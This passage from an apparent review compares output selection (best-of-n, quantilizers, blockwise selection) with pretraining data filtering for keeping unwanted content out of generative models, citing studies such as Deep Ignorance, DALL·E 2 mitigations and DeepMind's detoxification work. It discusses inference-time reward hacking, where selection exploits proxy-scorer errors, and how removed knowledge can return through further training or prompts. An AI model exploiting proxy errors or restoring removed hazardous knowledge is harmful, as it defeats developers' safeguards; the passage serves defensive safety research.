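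Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to selection favouring outputs outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it even when answers are far too long. Their experiment can't measure another source of error, the gap between what human labellers choose and what people actually want.

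More recent work explains the decline mathematically. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a selector by its root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ on the model's ordinary samples. On a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that best-of-n falls short of a good target distribution by at most about

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

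Here $C$ measures how much rarer good outputs are in the model than in the target. The first term shrinks with more draws because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good output. The second grows because the average error can be small even when the error on a rare output is large. An output with probability $1/N$ can have an error as large as $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$ without raising the average above $\varepsilon$, and it has a good chance of appearing among $N$ draws. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the possible error is 0.2 at 16 draws and covers the whole scale at 400. In some cases, the loss provably grows at this rate.

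Their remedy limits how strongly a high score can favour one sample. The program uses a batch of samples to find a cut-off score and rejects any sample below it. Above the cut-off, the chance of acceptance rises in proportion to the score. The program keeps drawing until it accepts a sample or reaches its limit on draws. A separate setting controls how cautious the method is, so extra draws bring its output closer to the intended distribution without making selection more aggressive. Its guaranteed minimum performance doesn't fall as the number of draws grows.

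The researchers tested both methods with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from 2024, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They compared each method's accuracy, using up to 8,192 draws, with the model's accuracy without selection.

| Selector | Parameters | Change with best-of-n | Change with the cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.61% | +0.87% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.10% | +5.61% |
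| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.12% | +12.03% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.12% | +12.44% |

The margins of error are about one percentage point, so the cautious method clearly helped with the weakest selector but made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison somewhat favours the cautious method, because the team chose the best setting for it but fixed best-of-n at 8,192 draws. Fewer draws might have prevented much of the damage from OASST.

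Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They argue that true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. It might improve and then decline, or decline from the start, in which case the developer shouldn't select with that proxy.

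This result does not hold for every bounded measure of true quality, although they state it that generally. Suppose the only good pictures are those between the 60th and 80th percentiles of the selector's scores and those in the top 0.1%. The chance of delivering a good picture is then 20% with one draw, 30% with three, 3% with 20 and 99% with 5,000. The result holds if true quality rises and then falls as the selector's score increases. Otherwise, a developer who stops adding draws at the first peak may miss a higher one.

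Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of true scores to estimate the point where stronger selection stops helping. It can set n or tune $\lambda$ in soft best-of-n, which picks a sample from the batch with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the sample's proxy score. When $\lambda$ is 0, every sample is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. In a test on 60,000 answers to one prompt, the researchers made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of scores. From about 50 draws, tuned soft best-of-n gave a true score about 10% higher than best-of-n. Because the researchers built the proxy's error into the test, this result shows how much a small flaw among the top scores can matter, but is little evidence of how common such flaws are.

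How hard a developer can safely select also depends on how much data the selector has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of human or artificial preference comparisons used to train the selector and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Since the divergence of best-of-n grows with $\ln n$, this suggests that the useful number of draws can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The improvement itself is slow. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

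Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of true scores and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on its preferences. They tried up to 8,192 draws on each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, against 57.1% for a straight line. The plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so for this proxy the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They left tests with human preferences to future work.

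### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits selection by choosing at random among good samples instead of always taking the best. The online essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, which draws on a proposal by Jessica Taylor, describes a quantilizer in terms of a trusted base distribution, a ranking of outputs, and a fraction $q$. The quantilizer returns a random output from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, so with $q = 0.1$ it picks from the best 10%. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a pure maximiser.

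The argument for this method is that it limits the damage even if the selector gives harmful outputs the highest scores. Outputs outside the top fraction have probability zero, and those inside it become $1/q$ times as likely as before. The same factor limits the average harm. If $c(y) \ge 0$ is the harm an output does, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(y)] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c(y)]$$

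If one sample in a million is disastrous, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ delivers a disastrous sample at most once in 10,000 times, however highly the selector scores it. Delivering only samples that reach a pass mark has exactly the same effect if a fraction $q$ of samples reach it, by the formula for rejection sampling in Beirami and colleagues.

Best-of-n is limited too, since it can multiply an output's probability by at most n, but this limit rises with every extra draw. With 1,000 samples, best-of-n can make a harmful output almost 1,000 times as likely. Picking at random from the 100 highest-scoring of those samples can make it at most 10 times as likely. Drawing a larger batch and still picking from the top tenth keeps the limit at 10.

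The guarantee depends on the base distribution being safe enough. If 5% of the illustration model's pictures contain the heron logo and the selector scores those pictures highly, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ might deliver the logo in half of its pictures. If curation first reduced the logo to 0.05% of pictures, it would appear in at most 0.5% of those delivered. The essay suggests using a generative model of human behaviour as the base distribution, but notes that such a model might also imitate people with bad intentions, or a deceptive AI. A reader argues in a comment that unsafe training data are a bigger worry than the statistical trade-off.

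According to another comment, the guarantee also requires a limit on how much worse an output can be than its score suggests. If a rare output could cause unlimited harm, multiplying its probability by 10 might be unacceptable, and the average harm under the base distribution might not be finite. The bound also applies to each delivery separately, so a one in 10,000 chance of disaster still means about 100 disasters in a million deliveries.

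The limit on rare disasters also applies to rare useful outputs, so a quantilizer can't make a brilliant solution more than $1/q$ times as likely. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizers add little to an ordinary generative model, because any extra power comes with extra risk and requires many more samples. One reply is that this is the wrong comparison, since quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that maximise a score. The mathematics supports this narrower claim, provided the base distribution is safe and the task doesn't require very rare outputs.

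### Selection during generation

The program can start selecting before the samples are finished. It can score partial texts or partly denoised images, drop the weak ones and spend the remaining computation on the others. If it starts 16 texts, scores them when they are a quarter finished and completes only the best four, it generates the equivalent of seven full texts instead of 16.

The benefit of early scoring depends on how well the early scores predict the final ones. If they predict them perfectly, the program keeps the 0.94 win rate of best-of-16. If they are no better than chance, it is effectively running best-of-4, with a win rate of 0.80. Generating seven finished texts would give 0.875 for the same amount of generation, so early scoring has to beat that to be worthwhile. Early scoring also takes some computation.

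Mudgal and colleagues proposed blockwise best-of-n in 2024. The program draws n versions of the next block of text, keeps the one with the best predicted outcome, and repeats this for each later block. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally achieves trade-offs between score and KL divergence similar to those of ordinary best-of-n, with an n ten times smaller.

We can see why by adding up the divergence from each block. Choosing the best of four versions moves the distribution by at most 0.64 nats, so doing it for four blocks in a row can move it by up to 2.55 nats. The program generates the equivalent of four full texts, while best-of-n would need about 34 to reach the same divergence. This is because the program can combine a good beginning with a good continuation, whereas ordinary best-of-n has to find both in the same sample.

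A large divergence is useful only if the program moves towards better outputs. An opening that looks weak may lead to an excellent ending, but the program can't recover an opening it has dropped. Particle methods reduce this risk by keeping several partial texts at once. At intervals, they copy some and drop others at random, with higher-scoring texts more likely to be copied. Khalaf and colleagues note that this resembles soft best-of-n applied to individual steps of reasoning.

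For images, the program can estimate the finished picture from a partly denoised one and score the estimate. Composition usually becomes visible before fine detail, so an early check may show whether the runner is on a beach. A small heron on a shoe may still be a blur at that stage, so the developer would need to check for it again in the finished picture.

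## Does removing data remove the ability?

Removing data can remove an ability that depends on precise facts, if those facts appear in only a small part of the training data. It works less well against general behaviors. The ability may also return if the model can assemble it from the remaining data or find what it needs in the prompt. Selecting outputs leaves the ability intact because it doesn't change the weights.

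### A language model trained without one subject

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on the same text without documents about a hazardous area of biology. They compared the models using harmless exam questions on related subjects as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

Their data filter starts with a list of keywords. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted subjects, then checked whether each term was relevant to the risk. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. The filter flags every document that contains at least two of these terms. About 91.6% of the pretraining documents are not flagged and need no further review.

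A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, can then check the documents that the keyword list flags. It removes a document if it gives any passage more than about a 1% chance of being about an unwanted subject. The developer can also skip the classifier and delete every flagged document. O'Brien and colleagues call this the strong filter, and it removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

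Most of the 8.42% of pretraining documents that the strong filter removed were probably harmless. When the researchers used the classifier with a threshold of 50% instead of 1%, the two stages together removed only 0.94%. In a test on labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the unwanted ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. The 44% doesn't apply to the pretraining data, because the test contained far more biology than the web does.

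Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the other 50 billion came from a final phase with more scientific papers and more examples of questions and instructions. The filtered models trained on some documents more than once so that every model received the same amount of text.

Each exam question has four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46% on the original exam. The researchers therefore removed 405 questions that three other language models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. They also used a second format in which the model never sees the four answers together. A program calculates how probable each answer is under the model, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

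| Filter in pretraining | Filter in the final phase | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General tests (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords (strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

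When the answers are scored separately, every filtered model does about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, the strong filter removes only about 42% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of the remaining lead may come from skill at multiple-choice exams, because the researchers removed only the questions that all three other models could guess. When the researchers trained one filtered and one unfiltered model on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, both improved by about two percentage points, so lack of practice with the format doesn't explain the gap between them.

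The general tests cover common sense, reading and knowledge of many academic subjects. The strong filter lowered the average by half a point, and the other filters raised it slightly. Differences this small may be due to chance, so there was no clear loss.

These are modest models. The unfiltered one scores 53% on the complete exam, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is slightly larger and was trained on much more text, scores 72%. Filtering may have a stronger effect in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, though they removed individual tokens rather than whole documents.

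### Resistance to further training

Anyone with a model's weights can train it further, so it may later gain an ability it lacked at release. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, using up to 10,000 weight updates. The filtered models recovered much less of the knowledge than models protected only after pretraining. The researchers estimate that filtering withstood over ten times as much further training as the best earlier protections. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles, which is closer to what an ordinary company might do, didn't restore the knowledge.

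A likely reason is that protections added after pretraining mostly suppress knowledge that is still in the weights. If the model never learned the subject, there is little hidden knowledge to recover, so someone has to teach it almost from the beginning.

Ten thousand steps is still not many, since the 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of what the model originally learned from. The researchers note that anyone who can run a hundred steps can cheaply run thousands more, and they expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. The harmless research collection they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, including its exams, and dangerous material might require rarer expertise. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how the effort put into such a collection relates to its effect. Their tests also can't rule out that a method they didn't try would recover more of the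 ability.

The researchers also had a language model rewrite the scientific papers with false information and added the results to the final training phase, hoping the model being trained would learn wrong answers. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and some models scored higher on the exam afterwards. The false papers may have taught them enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

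### Facts and behaviour

Filtering out toxic text has been less successful than filtering out scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two smaller models from another research team, one trained on ordinary data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to further training, and in one test it was clearly less resistant.

Filtering training data may remove scientific knowledge more effectively than the ability to write insults, because the two abilities depend on the data in different ways. A precise scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, so a developer can delete nearly all of its sources. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words, without any rare facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than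 against narrow behaviours.

The heron logo combines both cases. A model can learn the logo's exact outline only from pictures that show it, but can learn to put an emblem on a shoe from pictures of any brand. After the developer removes the pictures containing the heron logo, the model may still draw other logos on runners' shoes.

### When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge

The main limit of the method is that a filtered model can use knowledge it didn't learn in training. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered model all answered well. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still read and apply a text, an ability they learned from all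 their training data.

This matters most for models that can search the web. The researchers note that a model adds less help when a search can find the answer, because the user could have found it without the model. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, this limitation could even be useful. The developer could connect the model to a restricted library for trusted users and give everyone else only the filtered model.

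The researchers combined filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that trains the model to produce scrambled internal signals when it processes text on the unwanted subject. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using information about the subject even when the prompt contained the answer, a problem that filtering alone does not solve. The combination gave the best overall protection, but none of the defences withstood every test.

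For this reason they recommend several layers of defence. Safety engineers compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, so that an accident happens only when the holes line up. A second layer, like a second filter, helps most when it fails in different cases from the first.

### Control over the weights

A selector leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without it will get herons at the original rate. Kong and Chaudhuri (2022) make this argument in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs* for models that a developer hands to a third party. An output filter takes storage and computing time, and the developer cannot control whether the third party uses it.

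They also show that deleting the unwanted training examples may not be enough. Suppose a very simple model generates numbers by fitting a bell curve to its training data, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The developer wants no numbers at or beyond 1.5 in either direction, a region that contains 13.4% of the original distribution. After deleting all examples in this region, the developer fits a new bell curve to the rest. With plenty of data, its variance is

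$$1 - \frac{2a\,\varphi(a)}{2\Phi(a)-1} \approx 0.55, \qquad a = 1.5$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the original curve and $\Phi$ is the share of the distribution below a given point. The new standard deviation is about 0.74, and the new curve still puts about 4.3% of its samples in the forbidden region. The model can only produce bell curves, which have no sharp edges, so deletion removes about two thirds of the unwanted samples. A selector that rejects numbers beyond the limits would remove them all.

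Sometimes there is no data to delete, because the fault comes from the way the model works. Kong and Chaudhuri give the examples of blurred pictures and unnatural sounds in generated speech, which a model can produce even if its training data contain neither. Their solution is to edit the trained model, in their case a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates samples and another learns to tell them from real data. They teach the second network to treat unwanted samples as fakes, which trains the first to avoid them. This changes the model's weights, so, unlike a selector, it is included whenever the weights are shared. Later results from O'Brien and colleagues suggest that, at least in language models, changes made after pretraining are easier to undo than the effects of filtering the training data.

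A developer that hosts its model can check both prompts and outputs, and can replace a selector that misses herons on embroidered shoes. After publishing the weights, it can't recall users' copies or stop users from modifying them. Curation is then one of the few controls that still have an effect, but its mistakes are permanent. If the data filter missed the embroidered herons, every published copy may be able to draw them.

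Filtering training data can also help with hosted models. O'Brien and colleagues expect classifiers that check prompts to stop many attacks but not all. An attack that gets past the classifiers is less useful if the model doesn't have the knowledge the attacker wants.

### Rebuilding a concept from its parts

Removing a large and distinct group of images from the training data can nearly eliminate a model's ability to draw what they show. In *Pristine Models*, Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained image models on only the 131 classes of dogs and similar animals in ImageNet, a standard collection of images sorted into 1,000 classes, and compared them with models trained on all 1,000. When the dog-only models were asked for objects from the other 869 classes, a classifier recognised the requested object in 2% of the pictures from one type of model and 0% from another, compared with 67%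 and 56% for the same types trained on everything. The dog-only models also drew less varied dogs, so training on unrelated pictures had helped the full models draw dogs.

A model may be able to construct a removed concept if the remaining data contain all its parts, though it can't easily construct a garbage truck from pictures of dogs. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation, and they study it by training models on some combinations of features and then asking them to generate others.

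Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, on pictures of simple shapes. Each shape was a circle or triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which makes eight combinations. The training data included only four: one starting combination and the three that differ from it in a single feature. The model learned to draw the other four too. It learned the combinations closest to the training examples first, after about 20 passes through the data. It learned the small blue triangle, which differed from every training example in at least two features, after about 40.

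The last ability appeared quite suddenly. Okawa and colleagues explain that the model must get shape, colour and size right at once. If each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the whole picture is right only 22% of the time. At 90% each, it is right 73% of the time. A developer who tests a model for a removed combination could therefore see almost no correct pictures, even if the model is close to being able to draw it.

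The number of examples the filter misses also matters. In one experiment, the model quickly learned to change an object's colour after the researchers added about ten pictures of a combination it needed. It needed more to learn to change the shape, and made little progress below a certain number. Okawa and colleagues conclude that a filter needn't be perfect if it leaves fewer examples than this threshold. But the threshold can be low. If the illustration model's training data include 5,000 pictures of the heron logo and the filter misses 10% of them, 500 remain. Logos in photographs are harder to learn than plain shapes, so we can't say whether 500 would be enough for the model to learn the logo.

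Composition also depends on which examples remain. In another of their experiments, one feature appeared only on small triangles, and the model drew triangles when it should have drawn circles with that feature. Further training on the missing combinations didn't fix the problem. More recent studies have found similar limits:

- Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, arranged pairs of features in a ten-by-ten grid and removed up to eight of its diagonals from the training data. The more pairs they removed, the worse their models became at drawing the missing ones. New pairs of colours were easiest, followed by new pairs of colour and number. New pairs of colour and position were hardest.
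- Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, found that the number of different combinations in the training data mattered more than the number of pictures. Models that saw many combinations a few times each did better on new ones than models that saw a few combinations many times.
- *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) reports that standard diffusion models struggle to combine what they have learned when the result is far outside their training data. It leaves open whether other designs would do better.

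This suggests that a single missing combination is the easiest kind of missing content for a model to reconstruct, especially if the rest of its data are varied. Suppose the developer removes every picture of the heron logo but keeps photographs of real herons, striped fabrics and other companies' emblems. The model might then draw a striped heron emblem if a customer asks for one. It is less likely to reproduce the logo's exact outline, which no remaining picture shows, or to put the logo on shoes unprompted.

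Sethi and colleagues also tested features outside the range in the training data. A model trained on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels could draw circles with radii up to 24 pixels, but failed at 27 pixels and above. Removing a whole range of examples therefore removed the ability to draw them, except near the edges of that range.

Whether an ability returns can also depend on chance. When the same researchers trained ten models to draw arrows at angles from 45° to 315°, four learned to draw all the missing angles accurately, three made moderate errors, and three failed badly near 0°. All ten had the same design and range of training angles but different random seeds. A developer who finds an ability missing from one model therefore can't be sure it would be missing after another training run on the same curated data.

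Some researchers try to keep the useful parts of unwanted data without the unwanted concept. Rajan and colleagues trained models with a separate set of weights for unwanted concepts, which the developer can remove afterwards. In a small demonstration, they treated the handwritten digits 5 to 9 as unwanted, and only these digits appeared in thick strokes. After they removed the separate weights, the model could draw thick versions of 0 to 4 but no longer drew 5 to 9. In the ImageNet experiment, their best version drew a recognisable image of the requested dog 91% of the time, compared with 79% for the same type of model trained only on dogs. The classifier recognised almost none of the unwanted objects.

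*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) argues for a similar approach in language models, partly because it can tolerate missed labels. It cites a study in which the method still worked when the labels identified only half of the harmful examples. Like data filtering, both approaches require the developer to know which concepts are unwanted before training.

### What filtering does to the remaining data

Filtering can also change how a model responds to harmless prompts. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from its image generator's training data, which consisted of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Staff trained classifiers on a few hundred examples of each category, then repeatedly labelled more pictures that were hard for the classifiers. They set the thresholds to catch nearly all the unwanted pictures, because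 they thought it was easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures didn't break any rules.

To test its filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit or violent content when asked for it. However, it also produced almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", while the unfiltered version produced more men than women by a smaller margin. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased too.

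In the ideal case described earlier, removing sexual pictures would hardly affect the prompt "a ceo", because few pictures with that caption are sexual. The large change suggests that the filters wrongly removed ordinary pictures of women, that the model applied a shift it learned from other captions, or both. An output selector with the same bias could reject too many pictures of women, but it wouldn't change what the model generates.

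OpenAI corrected the balance by reweighting the remaining pictures. For a simple example, suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and the filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Two thirds of what remains are cats, but counting every dog twice restores the balance. To do this without choosing categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and gave each remaining picture $x$ the weight

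$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the picture gets a weight of 4. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier that recognises only broad types of picture. A perfect one would learn the filter's rule and give every remaining picture the same weight, because the filter raises the probability of each by the same factor. Reweighting therefore moves the training data away from the exact filtered distribution to keep the harmless part closer to the original.

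After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values. The retrained model's pictures were also much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed the bias. But reweighting can't restore the variety of the deleted pictures, and it doesn't remove any bias that was already in the original data.

Removing duplicates had a clearer effect. OpenAI generated pictures for 50,000 captions from the training data and found a few hundred that copied a training image. Almost all of these images were simple vector graphics, and every one had near-duplicates in the dataset. OpenAI then removed almost a quarter of the dataset as duplicates and trained a new model. It found no copies, even when it compared the 50,000 new pictures with the whole training set. People also slightly preferred the new model's pictures. The ability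 to copy training images depended on repetition here, so OpenAI could remove it while keeping one picture from each group of duplicates.

OpenAI later decided that its filters had been too strict. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, loosening them for the next version provided more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. The system also had protections outside the image model, such as ChatGPT's refusals of sensitive requests.

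### What developers say they do

Large developers now commonly filter pretraining data for safety, but they publish few details. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites 2025 documents from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as evidence that the practice is spreading. O'Brien and colleagues examined similar statements and found that none explained precisely what the developer had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the results. Without these details, outsiders can't tell how much filtering contributes to the safety of the companies' models.

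The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer of a newer language model filtered its data. The developer removed duplicates to limit memorisation, and also removed sexual content, sensitive personal information and other unnecessary personal data. It also trained a separate model to follow safety principles, then trained the final model to combine the safety model's behaviour with another model's skills. The report's account of the filtering doesn't say how much data was removed or measure the effect. The report says that future filters will target individual harms.

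Companies that host their models can also use classifiers while the model is running. Anthropic, for example, has published work on classifiers that defend its models against attempts to get round their safety training. Such classifiers don't require retraining the model, whereas a data filter has to find the unwanted material before training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality among the obstacles to large-scale filtering.

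## What happened when both were tried on the same task?

In 2021, researchers at DeepMind used both methods to keep insults, threats and hate speech out of a language model's output. Selecting outputs usually reduced toxic text more than filtering the training data did, and combining the two reduced it further. Filtering the data also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

### One model, three data filters and an output filter

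In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on C4, a collection of about 365 million web documents. The model is small and old, and it wasn't trained to follow instructions, so it just continues the text in its prompt.

The team called a text toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave a discussion. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a widely used classifier trained on online comments. Its score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a text is toxic.

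For curation, they trained three more models from scratch, each on only the documents with toxicity scores at or below a cutoff. Cutoffs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or higher, meaning they are more likely toxic than not, so the strictest filter removed about 130 documents for each one of these.

The selection method was rejection sampling with best-of-4 as a fallback, using the original model and a separate classifier. The program drew samples one at a time, up to four, and delivered the first that the classifier scored below 0.01. If none passed, it delivered the one with the lowest score.

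The test used 100,000 sentence openings from the web, some toxic and some not. Each model generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for every opening, as well as texts without a prompt. In a second test, the texts could be up to 100 tokens long. The table shows how often a batch of 25 texts contained at least one that Perspective API scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt | Toxic prompts, longer texts |
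|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Data filter, 85% kept | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Data filter, 57% kept | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Data filter, 22% kept | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| 85% kept, plus output filter | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 57% kept, plus output filter | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 22% kept, plus output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

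Each figure is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, so it is much higher than the share of individual continuations that are toxic. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk, the original model's figure of 0.87 would mean that about 7.8% of its continuations were toxic. The strictest data filter would reduce that share to 2.1%, the output filter to 1.5%, and the two together to 0.3%.

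The comparison should have favoured the data filters, because they used Perspective API, which also scored the results. The output filter used a different classifier, so it could easily pass texts that Perspective API would rate as toxic. The output filter still beat the strictest data filter in all three columns for short texts.

The results for longer texts are less clear. After toxic prompts, the strictest data filter did slightly better than the output filter (0.24 against 0.29), but the output filter still did better after non-toxic prompts (0.02 against 0.04). The longer texts are probably the better test, because cutting a text after 20 tokens can leave half a word that looks like an insult, and Perspective API's scores tended to match people's judgments better on longer texts. The results therefore show that an output filter with at most four tries roughly matched a data filter that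 threw away 78% of the documents, but not that it was better on toxic prompts.

The two filters also worked well together. If we again assume that every toxic prompt carries the same risk, the strictest data filter leaves 27% of the toxic texts and the output filter leaves 19%. If their errors were independent, the two together would leave about 5%, which corresponds to 0.09 in the table, compared with the measured 0.08. This is only a rough check because real prompts differ in risk, but the result is consistent with the two classifiers making mostly different mistakes.

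The curated models still produced toxic text after toxic prompts. Even with the strictest filter, which removed every document that Perspective API scored as likely to be toxic, 41% of batches after toxic prompts contained at least one toxic text, compared with 4% of batches without a prompt. The model probably picks up the tone from the prompt, much as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models picked up the facts they lacked from an abstract in the prompt.

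Results from an older model, GPT-2, give some support to this explanation. About 4.3% of its training documents were toxic, seven times the share in C4. Without a prompt, it produced a toxic text in 33% of batches, twice as often as the DeepMind model. After toxic prompts, the two models were almost equal, at 88% and 87%. The models also differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole pattern to their data.

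The team also tried steering the model's hidden states away from toxic text. After toxic prompts, steering reduced the original model's figure only from 0.87 to 0.76, and adding steering to the strictest data filter and the output filter left the figure at 0.08.

### Human ratings

At least three people rated each of 300 texts from every version of the model. They found less toxicity as the filters became stronger, which broadly confirms the automatic scores. However, they disagreed with many of the very high toxicity scores that Perspective API still gave.

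In their summary of the work, Welbl and colleagues report how people rated texts that the classifier had scored above 0.75 for toxicity. As the filters became stronger, the average score of these texts stayed at about 0.85, but the share that people called toxic fell almost to zero. Once the filters have removed most of the toxic texts, most of what the classifier still flags is flagged by mistake. One text that scored 0.90 described a Belgian-style beer, and another that scored 0.95 advertised double bass and bassoon lessons.

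Some of these mistakes follow a pattern. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's texts that scored above 0.5, compared with 30.2% of such texts from the model with the strictest data filter. One of the researchers read 50 random texts to check such scores and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear.

The small differences near the bottom of the table therefore deserve little weight. A fall from 0.13 to 0.08 might mean fewer insults, or fewer harmless texts that the classifier flags.

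### What the strict data filter did to the model

The usual measure of a language model's fit is its loss per token, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. On ordinary C4 documents, the loss rose from 2.37 for the original model to 2.42, 2.48 and 2.66 as the data filter became stricter. The probability given to the typical correct token fell from about 9.3% to 7.0%. A model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of the original's size, had a loss of 2.62 when trained on all the data.

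Accuracy fell more sharply on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a word that a reader can guess only from the wider passage. The original model got 50.1% right, and the curated models got 48.5%, 43.9% and 34.9%. The small model trained on everything got 41.9%, so the strictest data filter lowered accuracy more than removing two thirds of the parameters did.

Some of the rise in loss is intended, since a model that has never seen toxic text should predict it badly. With the strictest filter, the loss on toxic documents rose by 0.90, or 34%. But it also rose from 2.30 to 2.47 on the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.1. In the ideal case described earlier, the loss on kept documents should fall, because filtering makes them slightly more probable. The middle filter kept exactly the documents scoring below 0.1, and the loss on them rose only to 2.32, so most of the harm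 to clean text came from tightening the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05.

Welbl and colleagues saw no signs of overfitting to the smaller collections, which suggests that the narrower range of text mattered more than the smaller amount. A model trained on a random 22% of C4 would have tested this, but they don't report training one.

People hardly noticed the difference in the generated texts. They rated 97% of the strictest model's texts comprehensible and 90% consistent with the prompt, compared with 98% and 92% for the original. Short continuations may be too easy a test to show what a model has lost. The output filter, by contrast, leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

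### Text about and by marginalised groups

Data filtering worsened the model's predictions about some groups more than others. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. After filtering, its loss rose more for the sentences about women. The original model also predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than those about three other ethnic groups in the United States, but its loss rose the most for the sentences about Hispanic Americans.

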